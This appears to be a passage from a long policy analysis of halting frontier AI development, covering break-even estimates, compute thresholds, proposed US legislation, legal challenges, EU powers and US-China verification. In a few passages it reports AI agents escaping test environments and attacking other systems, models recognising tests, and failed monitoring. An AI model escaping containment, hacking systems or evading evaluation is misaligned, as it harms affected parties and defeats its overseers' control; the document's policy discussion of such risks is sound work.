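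These figures are opinions expressed as numbers, because there are no past cases to count. Hinton's two answers suggest how imprecise the numbers are. A government still has to act on some estimate, and it can at least find out which estimates would change its decision.

### A break-even calculation

Suppose AI has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe that destroys the whole value of the future. Suppose also that a halt would lower the chance to 8%, but each year of delay would reduce the future's remaining value by 1%. Without a halt, the expected value is 0.90 of what it would be with no risk or delay. A two-year halt is slightly better, at 0.92 × 0.99² = 0.902, but a three-year halt is worse, at 0.92 × 0.99³ = 0.893. The break-even point is about 2.2 years.

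The next table changes the numbers.

| Risk without a halt | Risk with a halt | Yearly cost of delay | Longest halt that pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8% | 1% | 2.2 years |
| 10% | 9% | 1% | 1.1 years |
| 10% | 5% | 1% | 5.4 years |
| 10% | 8% | 0.1% | 22 years |
| 10% | 8% | 3% | 0.7 years |
| 2% | 1.6% | 1% | 0.4 years |
| 50% | 40% | 1% | 18 years |
| 10% | 10.5% | 1% | None |

*Illustrative figures. A halt pays if it leaves the future with a higher expected value.*

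Suppose a halt removes a fifth of the risk and each year of delay reduces the value of a good outcome by 1%. A halt is then worthwhile for up to about five months if the initial risk is 2%, and for up to 18 years if it is 50%. Much of the disagreement over a halt therefore comes from different estimates of the risk, among people who may agree about everything else. The yearly loss matters just as much, since cutting it to a tenth makes the longest worthwhile halt ten times as long.

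The example assumes that a halt of any length lowers the risk by the same amount, which can't be right. A better rule is to keep waiting as long as another year lowers the risk enough to outweigh the loss from delay. If the risk starts at 8% and the yearly loss is 1%, the next year has to lower the risk by about 0.9 of a percentage point.

The value of a halt depends on what researchers do with the time, because waiting doesn't remove risk by itself. Carlsmith's *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026) distinguishes between the ability to restrain AI development, progress in making AI safe, and the ability to judge how dangerous AI is. A halt provides only the first. Amodei believes that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks it would take many years to make the risk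 very small (*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, 2026). Neither has much evidence, because no one has tried it, and the amount by which extra time would reduce risk is the least certain number in the calculation.

In the last row, the halt itself increases the danger. For example, China could overtake the United States, or development could resume too suddenly. A halt is not worth having in that case, however little it would sacrifice.

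### The benefits people would lose

Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years and greatly speed up economic growth. If he is right, a halt would delay those cures, and more people would die, as his father did, a few years before their disease became curable.

The 1% in the example is close to what this argument implies for people alive today. About 60 million people die each year, a little under 1% of the world's population. If superintelligence could end most disease and aging soon after it arrived, then with each year of delay, roughly that share of living people would miss out on a much longer life.

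The philosopher Nick Bostrom has worked on this trade-off for more than two decades. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), he argued that superintelligence needs human-friendly motives from the start, but also that it could protect people from other dangers. He concluded that it should be built with great care and as soon as possible. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), he included everyone who might ever live in his calculation and concluded that lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than ten million years.

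Bostrom's 2026 paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* considers only the effects on people who already exist. It compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since everyone now alive will die without superintelligence. On many of its assumptions, it makes sense to accept even a high risk of catastrophe, move quickly until superintelligence is within reach, and then pause briefly before using it fully.

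These conclusions differ mostly because of ethics. Someone who gives weight to future generations should put the yearly loss from a halt far below 1%. They can then justify a long halt for a small reduction in risk, but someone who cares only about people alive today and expects AI to defeat aging can't. A narrow halt would also cause a smaller loss than these figures suggest, unless the cures have to wait for superintelligence. Existing models would keep working, and specialized medical AI could continue to improve if the law exempted it.

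A halt might also become permanent by accident. The pseudonymous writer wolajacy (2026) argues in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* that today's progress depends on huge investment and that a pause would drive investors away. In wolajacy's view, this would lead to an "AI winter", and humanity might never build superintelligence. In the first example, even a 2.2% chance of losing superintelligence for good would cancel the benefit of the halt, if a future without it were worth nothing. That assumption is extreme, given how many people live good lives now. wolajacy also expects computing to keep getting cheaper in the long run, which makes a long delay more likely than a permanent loss.

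### A jump when the halt ends

A pause might make the most dangerous moment worse, because chips and better methods could accumulate while developers wait. Suppose a pause stops large training runs for three years. Each year, chip makers double the compute available, and researchers halve the amount needed for a given result. When the pause ends, a developer could train a model with 64 times the effective compute of the last one, and society would have had no chance to learn from the models in between.

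The pause would make the change more sudden but not earlier, though, because developers could have reached the same level by the same date or sooner without it. Regulators could also end a pause gradually. If they allowed effective compute to double every three months, the 64-fold jump would take 18 months. To stop methods from accumulating, the rules would have to cover research as well as training. Lifland favors capping the compute that companies may use for AI research, which would partly achieve this.

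This objection and the fear of an AI winter also weaken each other. If investors pull out, there will be fewer new chips to stockpile, and if they keep buying chips, hoping the pause will end, the industry won't collapse. The danger of a jump is a good reason to write the rules for restarting before the pause begins.

### Who would control the halt

Whoever controls a halt has great power, because they decide what it forbids, who gets an exception and when it ends. In *Who Owns the Machines?*, the software engineer Duncan (2026) warns that a handful of companies are using fear of AI to lock everyone else out of the technology. Governments could do the same on a larger scale. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock describe a proposal by the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner that the US government eventually bar private companies from the most advanced work and run the project itself. A halt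 with that exception would leave one government alone at the frontier, perhaps without much outside scrutiny.

A halt without exceptions would stop the leading developers while letting everyone behind them catch up to the limit. Advocates can also point out that an uninterrupted race might give its winner far more power than any regulator has. Legislators who worry about abuse could apply the same rules to military and intelligence agencies, let courts review decisions, and make the halt expire unless they renew it.

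Officials would still have some discretion. Amodei wants the government to be able to block dangerous models through a defined administrative process, so that decisions aren't arbitrary or secret. Lifland replies that disputed judgment calls are unavoidable while the science of risk is so poor, but still prefers the government's judgment to the companies' own. The fear of concentrated power is a strong argument against exempting the state from a halt, but a weaker one against a halt that binds the state too.

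### Stopping too early

A halt could also waste researchers' time if it came before they had anything useful to study. Amodei thinks a pause would have had this problem in 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking for one. Models then could not act coherently as agents or deceive people to any great extent, and he compares studying their alignment to learning about human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls current models an "almost endless gold mine" of insight.

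By Amodei's own account, then, this objection mostly no longer applies. People could raise it again at any time, because researchers will always learn more from next year's models than from this year's. Anyone who does needs to explain what they expect to learn from the next model that they can't learn from the present one, and why that justifies the extra danger.

A related hope is that people will act once the danger is plain. Google's chief executive called the underlying risk "pretty high" but argued that the higher it got, the more likely humanity was to rally. *Won't the situation get better once governments get more involved?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, criticizes him for this view, arguing that people in industry expect governments to solve the problem, while officials expect the engineers to do it.

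Winter and Bullock propose a compromise between acting early and acting late. Governments would build expertise and testing capacity and adopt reporting rules and whistleblower protections now, then decide later whether to use stronger powers. These measures have few downsides and would be useful under almost any view of AI. But they would not reduce the danger much if the critical period came before the institutions were ready, and Winter and Bullock themselves assume that building them takes a long time.

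### AI as a normal technology

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the view of AI that the case for a halt depends on. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades. A model may do well on tests long before hospitals, factories and courts can use it safely, because organizations have to change how they work and regulators limit the risks they may take. They also distinguish intelligence from power, because an AI can do only what people give it access to do, and people can monitor, restrict and shut off that access.

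Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a halt would be unnecessary and harmful, because keeping AI in few hands would concentrate power and leave society with fewer defenders if something went wrong. They prefer resilience, which means strengthening the systems an attacker would target, such as computer networks and defenses against disease.

Their point about slow adoption is persuasive for most of the economy but less so for AI research, where the developer is also the first user and no hospital or court has to change before a new model helps to build the next. METR's estimate that the pace of progress has doubled is therefore some evidence against their view, though faster progress in the laboratory doesn't prove that the effects outside will be fast. The incidents of 2026 can support either side. Monitoring and access limits failed at the leading companies, which undermines confidence in ordinary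 controls, but the damage was small and the companies tightened their security afterwards, much as they would with any other technology.

Someone who accepts the normal-technology view should put the risk near the 2% row of the table or below it, where even a short halt does only slightly more good than harm. The view would be much less convincing if an AI system kept control of important infrastructure after its developers had tried to stop it. It would be more convincing if AI research continued to accelerate for several years and ordinary security still contained the failures.

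### Ban, pause or slower pace

People who want to restrain frontier AI often cite the same evidence for different policies. Miotti, Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to prohibit superintelligence now. They think building it would usually lead to extinction, so they see little value in letting development continue while institutions catch up.

Lifland wants a pause in AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious, then negotiations for an international slowdown. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have development resume as slowly as the American lead allowed. The mathematician Olle Häggström also wants to stop. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he compares the industry to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who can't see the edge, and for whom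 slowing from 90 kilometers an hour to 50 isn't enough.

Supporters of a global pause also disagree about what companies should do in the meantime. The blogger Scott Alexander supports a global pause but opposes a campaign focused on getting companies to stop unilaterally. Mowshowitz (2026) answers in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* that people who are building something that might kill everyone should normally stop, and that this campaign and the one for a global pause can help each other.

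Others would pause only when a trigger is met, such as a model reaching a dangerous ability before its safeguards are ready. This avoids an unnecessary halt. Amodei, who opposes a unilateral pause, says Anthropic would stop if it believed that AI could not be built safely. But a trigger works only if someone can measure the danger and has to act on the result. METR doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. And according to a list by the policy advocate Nathan Calvin, which Mowshowitz reproduces, the company's latest safety policy drops earlier commitments to slow down or stop unilaterally if it can't provide enough assurance. Amodei defends the change as necessary for flexibility. A trigger that the company can revise under pressure gives the public little protection, so a government that chose this approach would need to put the trigger into law and have someone other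 than the company measure the danger.

Amodei mainly asks for a slower pace. His November proposal would keep a significantly more capable model out of AI research for its first 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model and estimated that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months, and Anthropic's current 14-day wait by 37 days. The delay is short because researchers would keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

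If each year of delay loses 1% of the value at stake, lowering the risk from 10% to about 9.7% would be enough to justify a delay of 126 days. That reduction is small enough that even people who doubt the case for a halt could reasonably accept such a rule. The delay is only about a third of the shortest extra time that Amodei hoped would make AI much safer, and far less than the many years Lifland thinks necessary.

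## How a government could stop frontier development at home

Whether Congress chose a ban, a pause or a 60-day wait, inspectors would need something to measure. They can't see a model's goals, and even its developer often doesn't know what a training run will produce until it is over. Proposals therefore focus on what officials can observe, such as chips, the number of operations in a training run, or a plan that a company files before training begins. A determined company could get around any one of these controls, so the more serious proposals combine several.

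### Chips and data centers

Advanced chips are the easiest thing to count because so few factories make them, and a data center that draws as much power as a city is hard to hide. In *The midterms weren't really about data centers*, Krueger (2026) writes, "We can stop AI, but we need to target the chips." Krueger is an AI researcher at the University of Montreal and founded the group Evitable.

A chip register would work roughly like a firearms register. Sellers would report every advanced chip, owners would report every transfer, and inspectors would compare the records with the hardware. The Commerce Department, which already licenses chip exports, could run it. A company might avoid the register by renting computing power abroad or by using large numbers of chips just below the performance cutoff. The register would also miss chips bought before it opened unless the law required their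 owners to declare them.

A moratorium on new data centers is simpler to enforce because construction sites are easy to see. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which Sanders introduced in March, would stop construction until Congress passes a law to protect the public from the dangers of AI. New York adopted a one-year moratorium in July. *‘I wouldn't call it panic’* (Long and Webb, 2026) reported that AI advocates feared New York's move would embolden Democrats elsewhere.

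But a construction moratorium would not halt frontier training, because the companies already have enough chips. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and a training run might achieve 40% of that. At this rate, OpenAI's 1.7 million H100 equivalents could perform 10^26 operations in less than two days. No company devotes all its chips to one run, but 100,000 H100s would need only about a month. A moratorium would mainly limit how fast the largest runs could grow in later years, and it would also delay data centers unrelated to frontier AI.

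### Reporting duties

A reporting duty gives the government information but doesn't limit training. Biden's 2023 executive order required companies to tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, and to share the results of their safety tests. Companies supply the figures themselves, so officials need an independent source, such as a chip register or an electricity bill, to catch a false report. A company could also avoid the duty by describing one large project as several small experiments.

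The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill in Congress, would give officials much more authority. Developers would have to join a testing program at the Department of Energy and hand over code, training data and model weights (the internal numbers that training adjusts) on request, according to the bill tracker LegisTrack. The program would include classified tests and attempts to break a model's safeguards. Another tracker, Congress Docket, lists a fine of at least $1 million a day for violators. The minimum fine would add less than 1% to Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure, which came to about $109 million a day in the third quarter of 2026.

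Reports can't stop a training run, though officials would struggle to enforce anything stronger without them.

### How a compute threshold loses force

A government could use the same information to ban training runs above a compute threshold. Developers can calculate a run's compute in advance from the model's size and the amount of data, and an inspector can check the figure by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and the running time. LawAI, a legal research institute, calls thresholds "an excellent initial filter" in its comments on a draft California report, but recommends pairing them with tests of what models can do.

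The main weakness of a compute limit is that developers keep finding ways to get the same result with less computation. If methods become three times as efficient each year, a result that took 10^26 operations will take about 3.3 × 10^25 after one year and 1.1 × 10^25 after two. A company could then legally train a model as strong as those that a ban on runs above 10^26 operations was meant to prevent.

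Estimates of the real rate vary. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, Epoch AI, 2024) estimated that the compute needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months, with a range of five to 14 months. That is an efficiency gain of about 2.8 times a year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3. In early 2025, Amodei guessed that the gain was about four times a year.

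| Efficiency gain per year | Operations needed after two years | Time until 10^25 is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 times | 3.1 × 10^25 | 3.9 years |
| 2.8 times | 1.3 × 10^25 | 2.2 years |
| 3 times | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.1 years |
| 4 times | 6.3 × 10^24 | 1.7 years |
| 5.3 times | 3.6 × 10^24 | 1.4 years |

*For a result that takes 10^26 operations today.*

Both estimates predate the acceleration that METR measured in 2026, so the current rate may well be above the middle of the table. A halt would probably reduce the rate, because researchers test new methods on large runs, but would not bring it to zero.

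The obvious remedy is to lower the threshold. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed that states forbid training above one limit and regulate it above another, and that both limits fall as methods improved. LawAI suggests periodic reviews and a designated body with the expertise to update the figure. But the threshold can't keep falling indefinitely. If training becomes three times as efficient each year, a limit of 10^26 operations would have to fall to about 1.4 × 10^23 within six years, which 1,000 H100s can perform in four days. By then regulators would be supervising universities and small companies. A compute threshold is therefore better suited to a pause of a few years than to a permanent ban.

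Companies also have quicker ways around a threshold. They can train a small model on a large model's answers, or start from a model that someone else has published and count only the compute they add. They can also let a finished model work longer on each problem, which uses compute after training has ended. A careful law would count all the compute that went into a system, including what was used to train its predecessors, but an inspector would find that total much harder to verify than the compute for a single training run.

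### Permission to train and permission to release

Under a training license, a company must submit a plan that describes the training run, its security and its safety tests, and may not begin until an agency approves. This is the earliest of these controls and the only one that can prevent a dangerous model from existing. But the agency has to judge a model that nobody has built, using documents the applicant wrote. A company might also avoid the requirement by keeping each run just below the licensing threshold, or by presenting a new model as further training of a licensed one.

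Approval before release gives the agency an actual model to test, but a company can avoid it by not releasing the model. A rule about releases would not have prevented OpenAI's agents from escaping and attacking Hugging Face, because OpenAI was still testing them. It also would not prevent recursive self-improvement, which would take place inside the company. Testing also becomes less informative if models can recognize a test.

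Approval before release could satisfy someone who mainly fears misuse by customers, but someone who mainly fears loss of control also needs rules for training and internal use.

Zvi Mowshowitz's *RTFB* reviews a 2024 model law that combined permits, hardware monitoring, legal liability and emergency powers under a new Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration. The later proposals in Congress contain many of the same provisions.

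### Liability and emergency orders

Liability makes a developer pay for the harm its models cause. Courts assess the harm after it happens, so officials don't have to predict which models are dangerous. This works reasonably well for common harms that developers can afford to pay for. But a company cannot pay more than it owns, so the threat of damages beyond that would not make it more careful, and after an extinction no lawsuit would be possible. Victims may also be unable to prove which model harmed them. Compulsory insurance would help cover damages that developers could not pay themselves, but insurers have almost no past cases to use in setting premiums.

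An emergency order is for cases in which officials see a danger and have no time for a trial. An agency could order a company to stop a run, disconnect a model or shut down a cluster, but it would first need to know about the problem. OpenAI's own reviewers learned of the September escape within minutes, but the company took five days to announce the pause that followed. An emergency power is of little use unless companies must alert the government as soon as their own alarms go off, and in practice it would not reach a company that kept quiet.

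### The Sanders-Casar bill

The bill that Sanders and Casar unveiled on September 23, 2026 uses most of these tools together. It would permanently ban building or deploying superintelligence. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that the text defines superintelligence in two ways, and that either is enough:

- a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks;
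- a system that could work out how to destroy humanity or strip it of power, and then do so.

The outline that Sanders and Casar released earlier that month set a lower bar, covering systems that only matched people across a broad range of tasks. The change narrows the ban but doesn't specify which people a model must outperform. Beating the average adult at most tasks is much easier than beating the best specialist in each field. The second definition, which concerns a model's ability to disempower humanity, fits the actual fear better, but nobody can safely test for that ability.

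Lawmakers can partly avoid this problem by acting on earlier signs. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". These include a system's capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans, or modify its own functions. Stan, working from the sponsors' summary, describes self-modification as a warning sign.

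The difference between those two accounts matters because current models can already write a convincing lie, so a ban on anything with the capacity to deceive could cover ordinary chatbots. If the list only triggers closer review, it would work as an early warning and its breadth would do less harm. Congress could make the ban workable by requiring a serious degree of each ability and naming the test that measures it.

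The pause is easier to define. It would apply immediately to work on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations, which is less than a tenth of what the largest runs of 2025 probably used. Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above that level by the middle of 2025, so the pause would affect more than the leading companies. Casar said it would not stop all AI systems and spoke hopefully of "medical breakthroughs". A low threshold also stays useful for longer as training becomes more efficient. If efficiency triples each year, companies would need a little over two years to achieve with fewer than 10^25 operations a result that now takes 10^26.

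The pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. A president who disliked the pause could end it early by filling the posts quickly and approving weak rules, and one who wanted it to last could leave posts empty. The conditions test whether the government is ready rather than whether AI is safe, and one could happen years before the other.

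After the pause, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would submit a plan before development and obtain final approval before public deployment. A board of scientific and technical advisers would help the department write the rules. Approval before release comes only after the AI has been built, and the plan fills part of that gap, provided that the department can reject it and inspect the company's later work. Cappelletti reports that violators could face up to 20 years in prison in some cases. That would deter executives far more than a fine of $1 million a day, which their company could pay for them.

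The bill would also direct the new department to seek international agreements with the State Department's help, but the American pause would take effect whether or not any were reached. Casar said some people in the tech industry had objected to pausing without such agreements.

### Slotkin's plan

Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, called in December for an immediate pause on developing the most advanced models, building new data centers, and selling powerful chips to China. *Slotkin Calls for Pause on Advanced AI Development, Chip Sales to China* (Popli, 2026) reports that she presented this as a matter of national security. She also proposed a bipartisan joint committee of Congress to oversee AI safety, modeled on the 1946 atomic energy committee. *US Sen. Elissa Slotkin calls for moratorium on advanced AI projects* (McNamara, 2026) reports that she also proposed an oversight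 agency and an "AI Bill of Rights."

The plan resembles the Sanders-Casar bill combined with Sanders's earlier data-center bill. The construction pause would do little in the first months, for the reasons above, but it would stop companies from stockpiling capacity to use when the model pause ended. This would reduce the risk of a sudden jump afterward, which a pause on training alone would increase. The joint committee would give members of Congress from both parties a continuing role, whereas the Sanders-Casar bill leaves most decisions to a department that answers to the president.

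Slotkin set out her ideas in an interview and a video. In *Now is the moment for action*, Slotkin (2026) asks for guardrails "Now. Not in a year or two." A statute based on her ideas would still have to define which models count as the most advanced and what would end the pause. The Sanders-Casar bill defines both, though its definitions have problems, so it is the better guide to what a legal halt would involve.

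### What a president could order today

No federal statute clearly authorizes a president to stop American companies from training AI models, but several existing laws offer something to work with.

The Defense Production Act lets a president put national defense orders ahead of a company's other work and allocate scarce materials. On a broad reading, the president could direct advanced chips away from frontier training and toward defense projects. On a narrow reading, the act can't support a general order not to make something, because Congress passed it in 1950 to get things made. Biden relied on the act for the reporting requirement in his 2023 executive order, and critics objected that even this stretched it. The narrow reading seems more convincing when applied to a halt.

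Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a president who declares an emergency over a foreign threat can block dealings in which foreigners have an interest. A president could use the act against overseas investors and customers, but mostly not against an American company training a model in Texas with American money. The Supreme Court also ruled in February 2026 that the act does not authorize tariffs, which suggests that the justices would be reluctant to read its general wording as a power to halt an industry.

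Export law is a firmer but indirect route. Sharing controlled technology with a foreign national counts as an export even inside the United States. The Commerce Department could therefore require licenses to share the most advanced research methods with foreign researchers, whom frontier companies employ in large numbers. This could slow the companies considerably without stopping any of them outright.

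The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, has made companies delete algorithms they built with improperly obtained data. It could seek the same remedy against a frontier model, but it would need to prove a violation in each case.

Lawyers who doubt that a president could use these powers together to halt frontier development usually start with the steel seizure case of 1952. Harry Truman had taken over the country's steel mills during the Korean War to prevent a strike, and the Supreme Court ruled that he needed authority from Congress. Since 2022 the court has also required clear authorization from Congress before agencies decide questions of vast economic importance. Defenders of presidential power can reply that judges defer more to the executive on national security, particularly when a foreign country is involved.

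A court might well allow a two-week order against one company whose agents were attacking other people's computers. A judge would probably block an open-ended halt for the whole industry, although companies might obey it for the days or weeks before the ruling.

### Constitutional challenges to a statute

Congress has ample power to regulate a national industry, so a statute would avoid most of these problems. Companies would still challenge it, and a judge could suspend it while the case went on.

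A legal challenge to a halt would probably rest mainly on free speech. A federal appeals court held in 2000 that computer source code is protected expression. Another ruled a year later that Congress could still forbid people to distribute a program for unlocking DVDs, because the law targeted what the program did rather than what it expressed. A limit on training looks much like the second case, since it restricts an industrial process regardless of what the model might later produce. The Supreme Court's unanimous 2025 decision upholding the law that forced a sale or ban of TikTok also helps the government, because the Court accepted national security reasons for burdening a service that millions of people used to express themselves.

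Requiring approval before release is more open to legal challenge. Courts are suspicious of any requirement to get an official's permission before publishing, and since 1965 the Supreme Court has required film censors to decide quickly and allow prompt review by a judge. If model outputs or published weights count as speech, an AI department would need similar safeguards. Rules that stopped researchers from publishing methods would be the hardest to defend. This could leave a serious gap in a long halt, because better methods reduce the compute needed to train a capable model and so make a compute threshold less effective.

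Companies could also claim compensation, because the Constitution forbids the government from taking private property without paying for it. In 2002 the Supreme Court held that a 32-month moratorium on building around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking. A pause of similar length should therefore be fairly safe from such claims, particularly if companies can keep using their chips to serve customers. A permanent ban would be riskier, though the hardware would keep most of its value.

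The prison sentences create a separate problem. A criminal law must give people fair notice of what it forbids, and a developer could reasonably ask how to know in advance whether a model will beat humans in "most domains or tasks". A limit of 10^25 operations avoids this problem, so it is the easiest rule to defend in court, but it also becomes outdated fastest as a measure of danger. A statute would reduce both problems if it used a compute limit for criminal penalties and ability tests for licensing decisions.

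### What the European Union can do

The European Commission already has some of these powers. Since August 2, 2026, the EU's AI Act has let it evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (2026). The maximum fine is 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

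The act uses the same threshold as the Sanders-Casar bill, 10^25 operations, but its requirements are much milder. It presumes that a model above the threshold poses systemic risk, and the provider can continue training but must assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

The first test may come soon. Reuters, citing a Bloomberg report of December 4, said that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as early as that month, after both disclosed that their agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. The Commission had already asked how the two companies contained and tested their models, according to *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (The Next Web, October 2026). Even a regulator that already has its powers has therefore spent months preparing a formal case, which would be far too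 slow in an emergency.

Some lawyers also argue that the act's exemption for research puts this kind of testing outside the Commission's authority. If they are right, the Commission could take a finished model off the European market but could do little about an unreleased one that escaped from a laboratory in California. The threat of losing European customers might still persuade a company to change how it tests. Congress could regulate the laboratory directly, because the staff and most of the data centers are in the United States, but the law would have to cover training and internal use as well as sales.

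## Whether a halt could hold between the United States and China

The usual objection to an American halt is that China would carry on and overtake the United States, which would then have given up its lead without preventing superintelligence. When Dario Amodei proposed slowing down in September, he warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead, "creating significant national security risk" (ABC News, *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?*, 2026).

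For China to overtake the United States during an American halt, Chinese developers must be close behind and able to keep advancing on their own, and they or their government must want to. There is good evidence that they are close. It is much less clear how fast they could advance without American chips and models, or how much Beijing wants superintelligence.

### How far behind China is

The gap of six or seven months between the best downloadable Chinese model and the best closed models was in hacking skills. The gap may differ for other abilities, and the comparison leaves out models that developers on either side have not released.

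China is further behind in chips. Washington has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and the best chip Chinese companies can now buy with a license is Nvidia's second-tier H200. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that Chinese companies were ordering few H200s while China tried to build its own chip industry, which he thought was "probably many years behind". Bessent has a reason to present the restrictions as a success, but Chinese chip makers do face a serious obstacle, because they can't buy the most advanced machines for printing circuits, which only the Dutch company ASML makes.

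Some Chinese developers get around the restrictions by renting computing power in other countries, and others by using smuggled chips. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000.

Chinese companies also learn from American models through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic competes with all three, and how much their models improved can't be inferred from the number of exchanges. Distillation can't fully explain China's progress, since DeepSeek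 has also published training methods that developers elsewhere have adopted. But it probably narrows the gap, and it makes Chinese progress depend partly on American progress. If American companies stopped building stronger models, Chinese companies would soon have no stronger American models to distill.

How long the United States could stop before losing its lead depends on how fast Chinese developers would advance without American models to learn from. Suppose Chinese models today match American models from seven months ago. If American developers stop and Chinese developers advance as fast as the Americans did, they will catch up in seven months. At half that speed they will take 14 months, and at a quarter, 28. They could take less than seven if AI started to speed up Chinese research as much as it has sped up Anthropic's. Nobody has measured how much Chinese developers would slow down,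 so the objection that China would catch up is strong against a halt of several years but weak against one of three months.

### Whether Beijing wants the same race

China's main national AI policy, the "AI Plus" plan of August 2025, is mostly about spreading AI through factories, public services and consumer products, and it sets no date for superintelligence. Some Chinese companies are more ambitious. DeepSeek's founder has described human-level general AI as the company's goal, and in 2025 Alibaba's chief executive laid out a path to superintelligence.

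President Xi Jinping regularly calls for AI to stay under human control. In July he asked for shared governance rules and technical standards (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). That month, China also launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. According to Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026), China pitched it to developing countries as a way to share AI instead of letting a few American companies dominate. This is a plan to win customers and influence rather than to stop AI development.

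The Chinese government probably cares less about superintelligence than the American companies do, and more about using the AI that already exists. This could change quickly, because a clear demonstration that superintelligence was near would give both governments a reason to invest heavily in it. But the Chinese government could stop its own companies more easily than an American president could, because it doesn't need to persuade a legislature or win in court.

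### Stopping alone

Some people argue that the United States should halt regardless of what China does. If MIRI's researchers are right that superintelligence would kill everyone no matter who built it, there is no value in building it first. American companies are also closest to building it, so an American halt would delay the danger by at least the length of their lead.

If the United States halted alone and China reached the same point a year or two later and kept going, the halt would have achieved little unless the delay had produced better alignment methods or an agreement. Someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 10% and greatly fears Chinese dominance could reasonably think a unilateral halt isn't worth it.

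A short halt is much less risky. Three months would use up less than half of a seven-month lead even if China advanced at full speed, and the American companies would still have far more chips when they restarted. A short halt would also show other governments that Washington was prepared to give something up.

### Slowing China first

Other people want the United States to lengthen its lead over China, mainly through export controls, before any halt. On November 16, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centers where Chinese companies rent computing power. If controls like these halved the speed of Chinese progress, the United States could stop for twice as long before China caught up.

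Controls on chips do not prevent theft. A model's weights are files, and a spy who copied them would save a Chinese developer the whole cost of training. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by Sella Nevo and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, concluded that AI companies would probably need help from national security agencies to keep out the most capable state hackers. American companies could also make distillation harder by checking who their customers are and blocking accounts with suspicious patterns of questions, though a determined developer could still spread its questions over many accounts.

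Slowing China makes diplomacy harder. Roytburg reports that looser chip controls were among Xi's main requests in September. Pakistan, a founding member of China's new organization, told the UN Security Council that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology." A government is less likely to accept limits if it believes its rival is using safety as an excuse to hold it back. The controls also encourage China to make its own chips, which American companies could not count.

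The United States could, however, offer to relax some export controls in exchange for inspections. This offer will lose value as Chinese chips improve, so a government that plans to make it should do so while China still needs the restricted chips.

### How each side could check the other

A joint halt would directly address the China objection, but each government would need to know that the other had stopped. As with a domestic halt, most proposals start with chips, because inspectors can count them.

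The table gives the number of H100 chips a government would need to complete a secret training run in a year.

| Size of the run | H100s needed | Electricity |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 operations | 80 | 0.1 megawatts |
| 10^25 operations | 800 | 0.9 megawatts |
| 10^26 operations | 8,000 | 9 megawatts |
| 10^27 operations | 79,000 | 87 megawatts |

*Assumes that each chip achieves 40% of its top speed and draws 1.1 kilowatts, the average for OpenAI's chips at the end of 2025.*

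Anyone secretly breaking a halt to train models well beyond those of 2025 would need tens of thousands of chips, which are hard to hide. Repeating a training run of 10^26 operations would take 8,000, and that number will fall as methods improve.

Each country would need a register of its advanced chips, much like the one the Commerce Department could run in the United States. The registers would miss smuggled chips and any that a Chinese factory made in secret. Small errors matter because if a country had a million H100s and its register missed 1% of them, those 10,000 chips could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in under ten months.

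**Data-center inspection.** Inspectors would visit the declared sites, compare serial numbers with the register and check what the chips were doing. If the halt allowed existing products to keep running, inspectors would have to distinguish training a new model from answering customers' questions. The two can look much alike from the outside, because a model spends most of its time in reinforcement learning generating answers.

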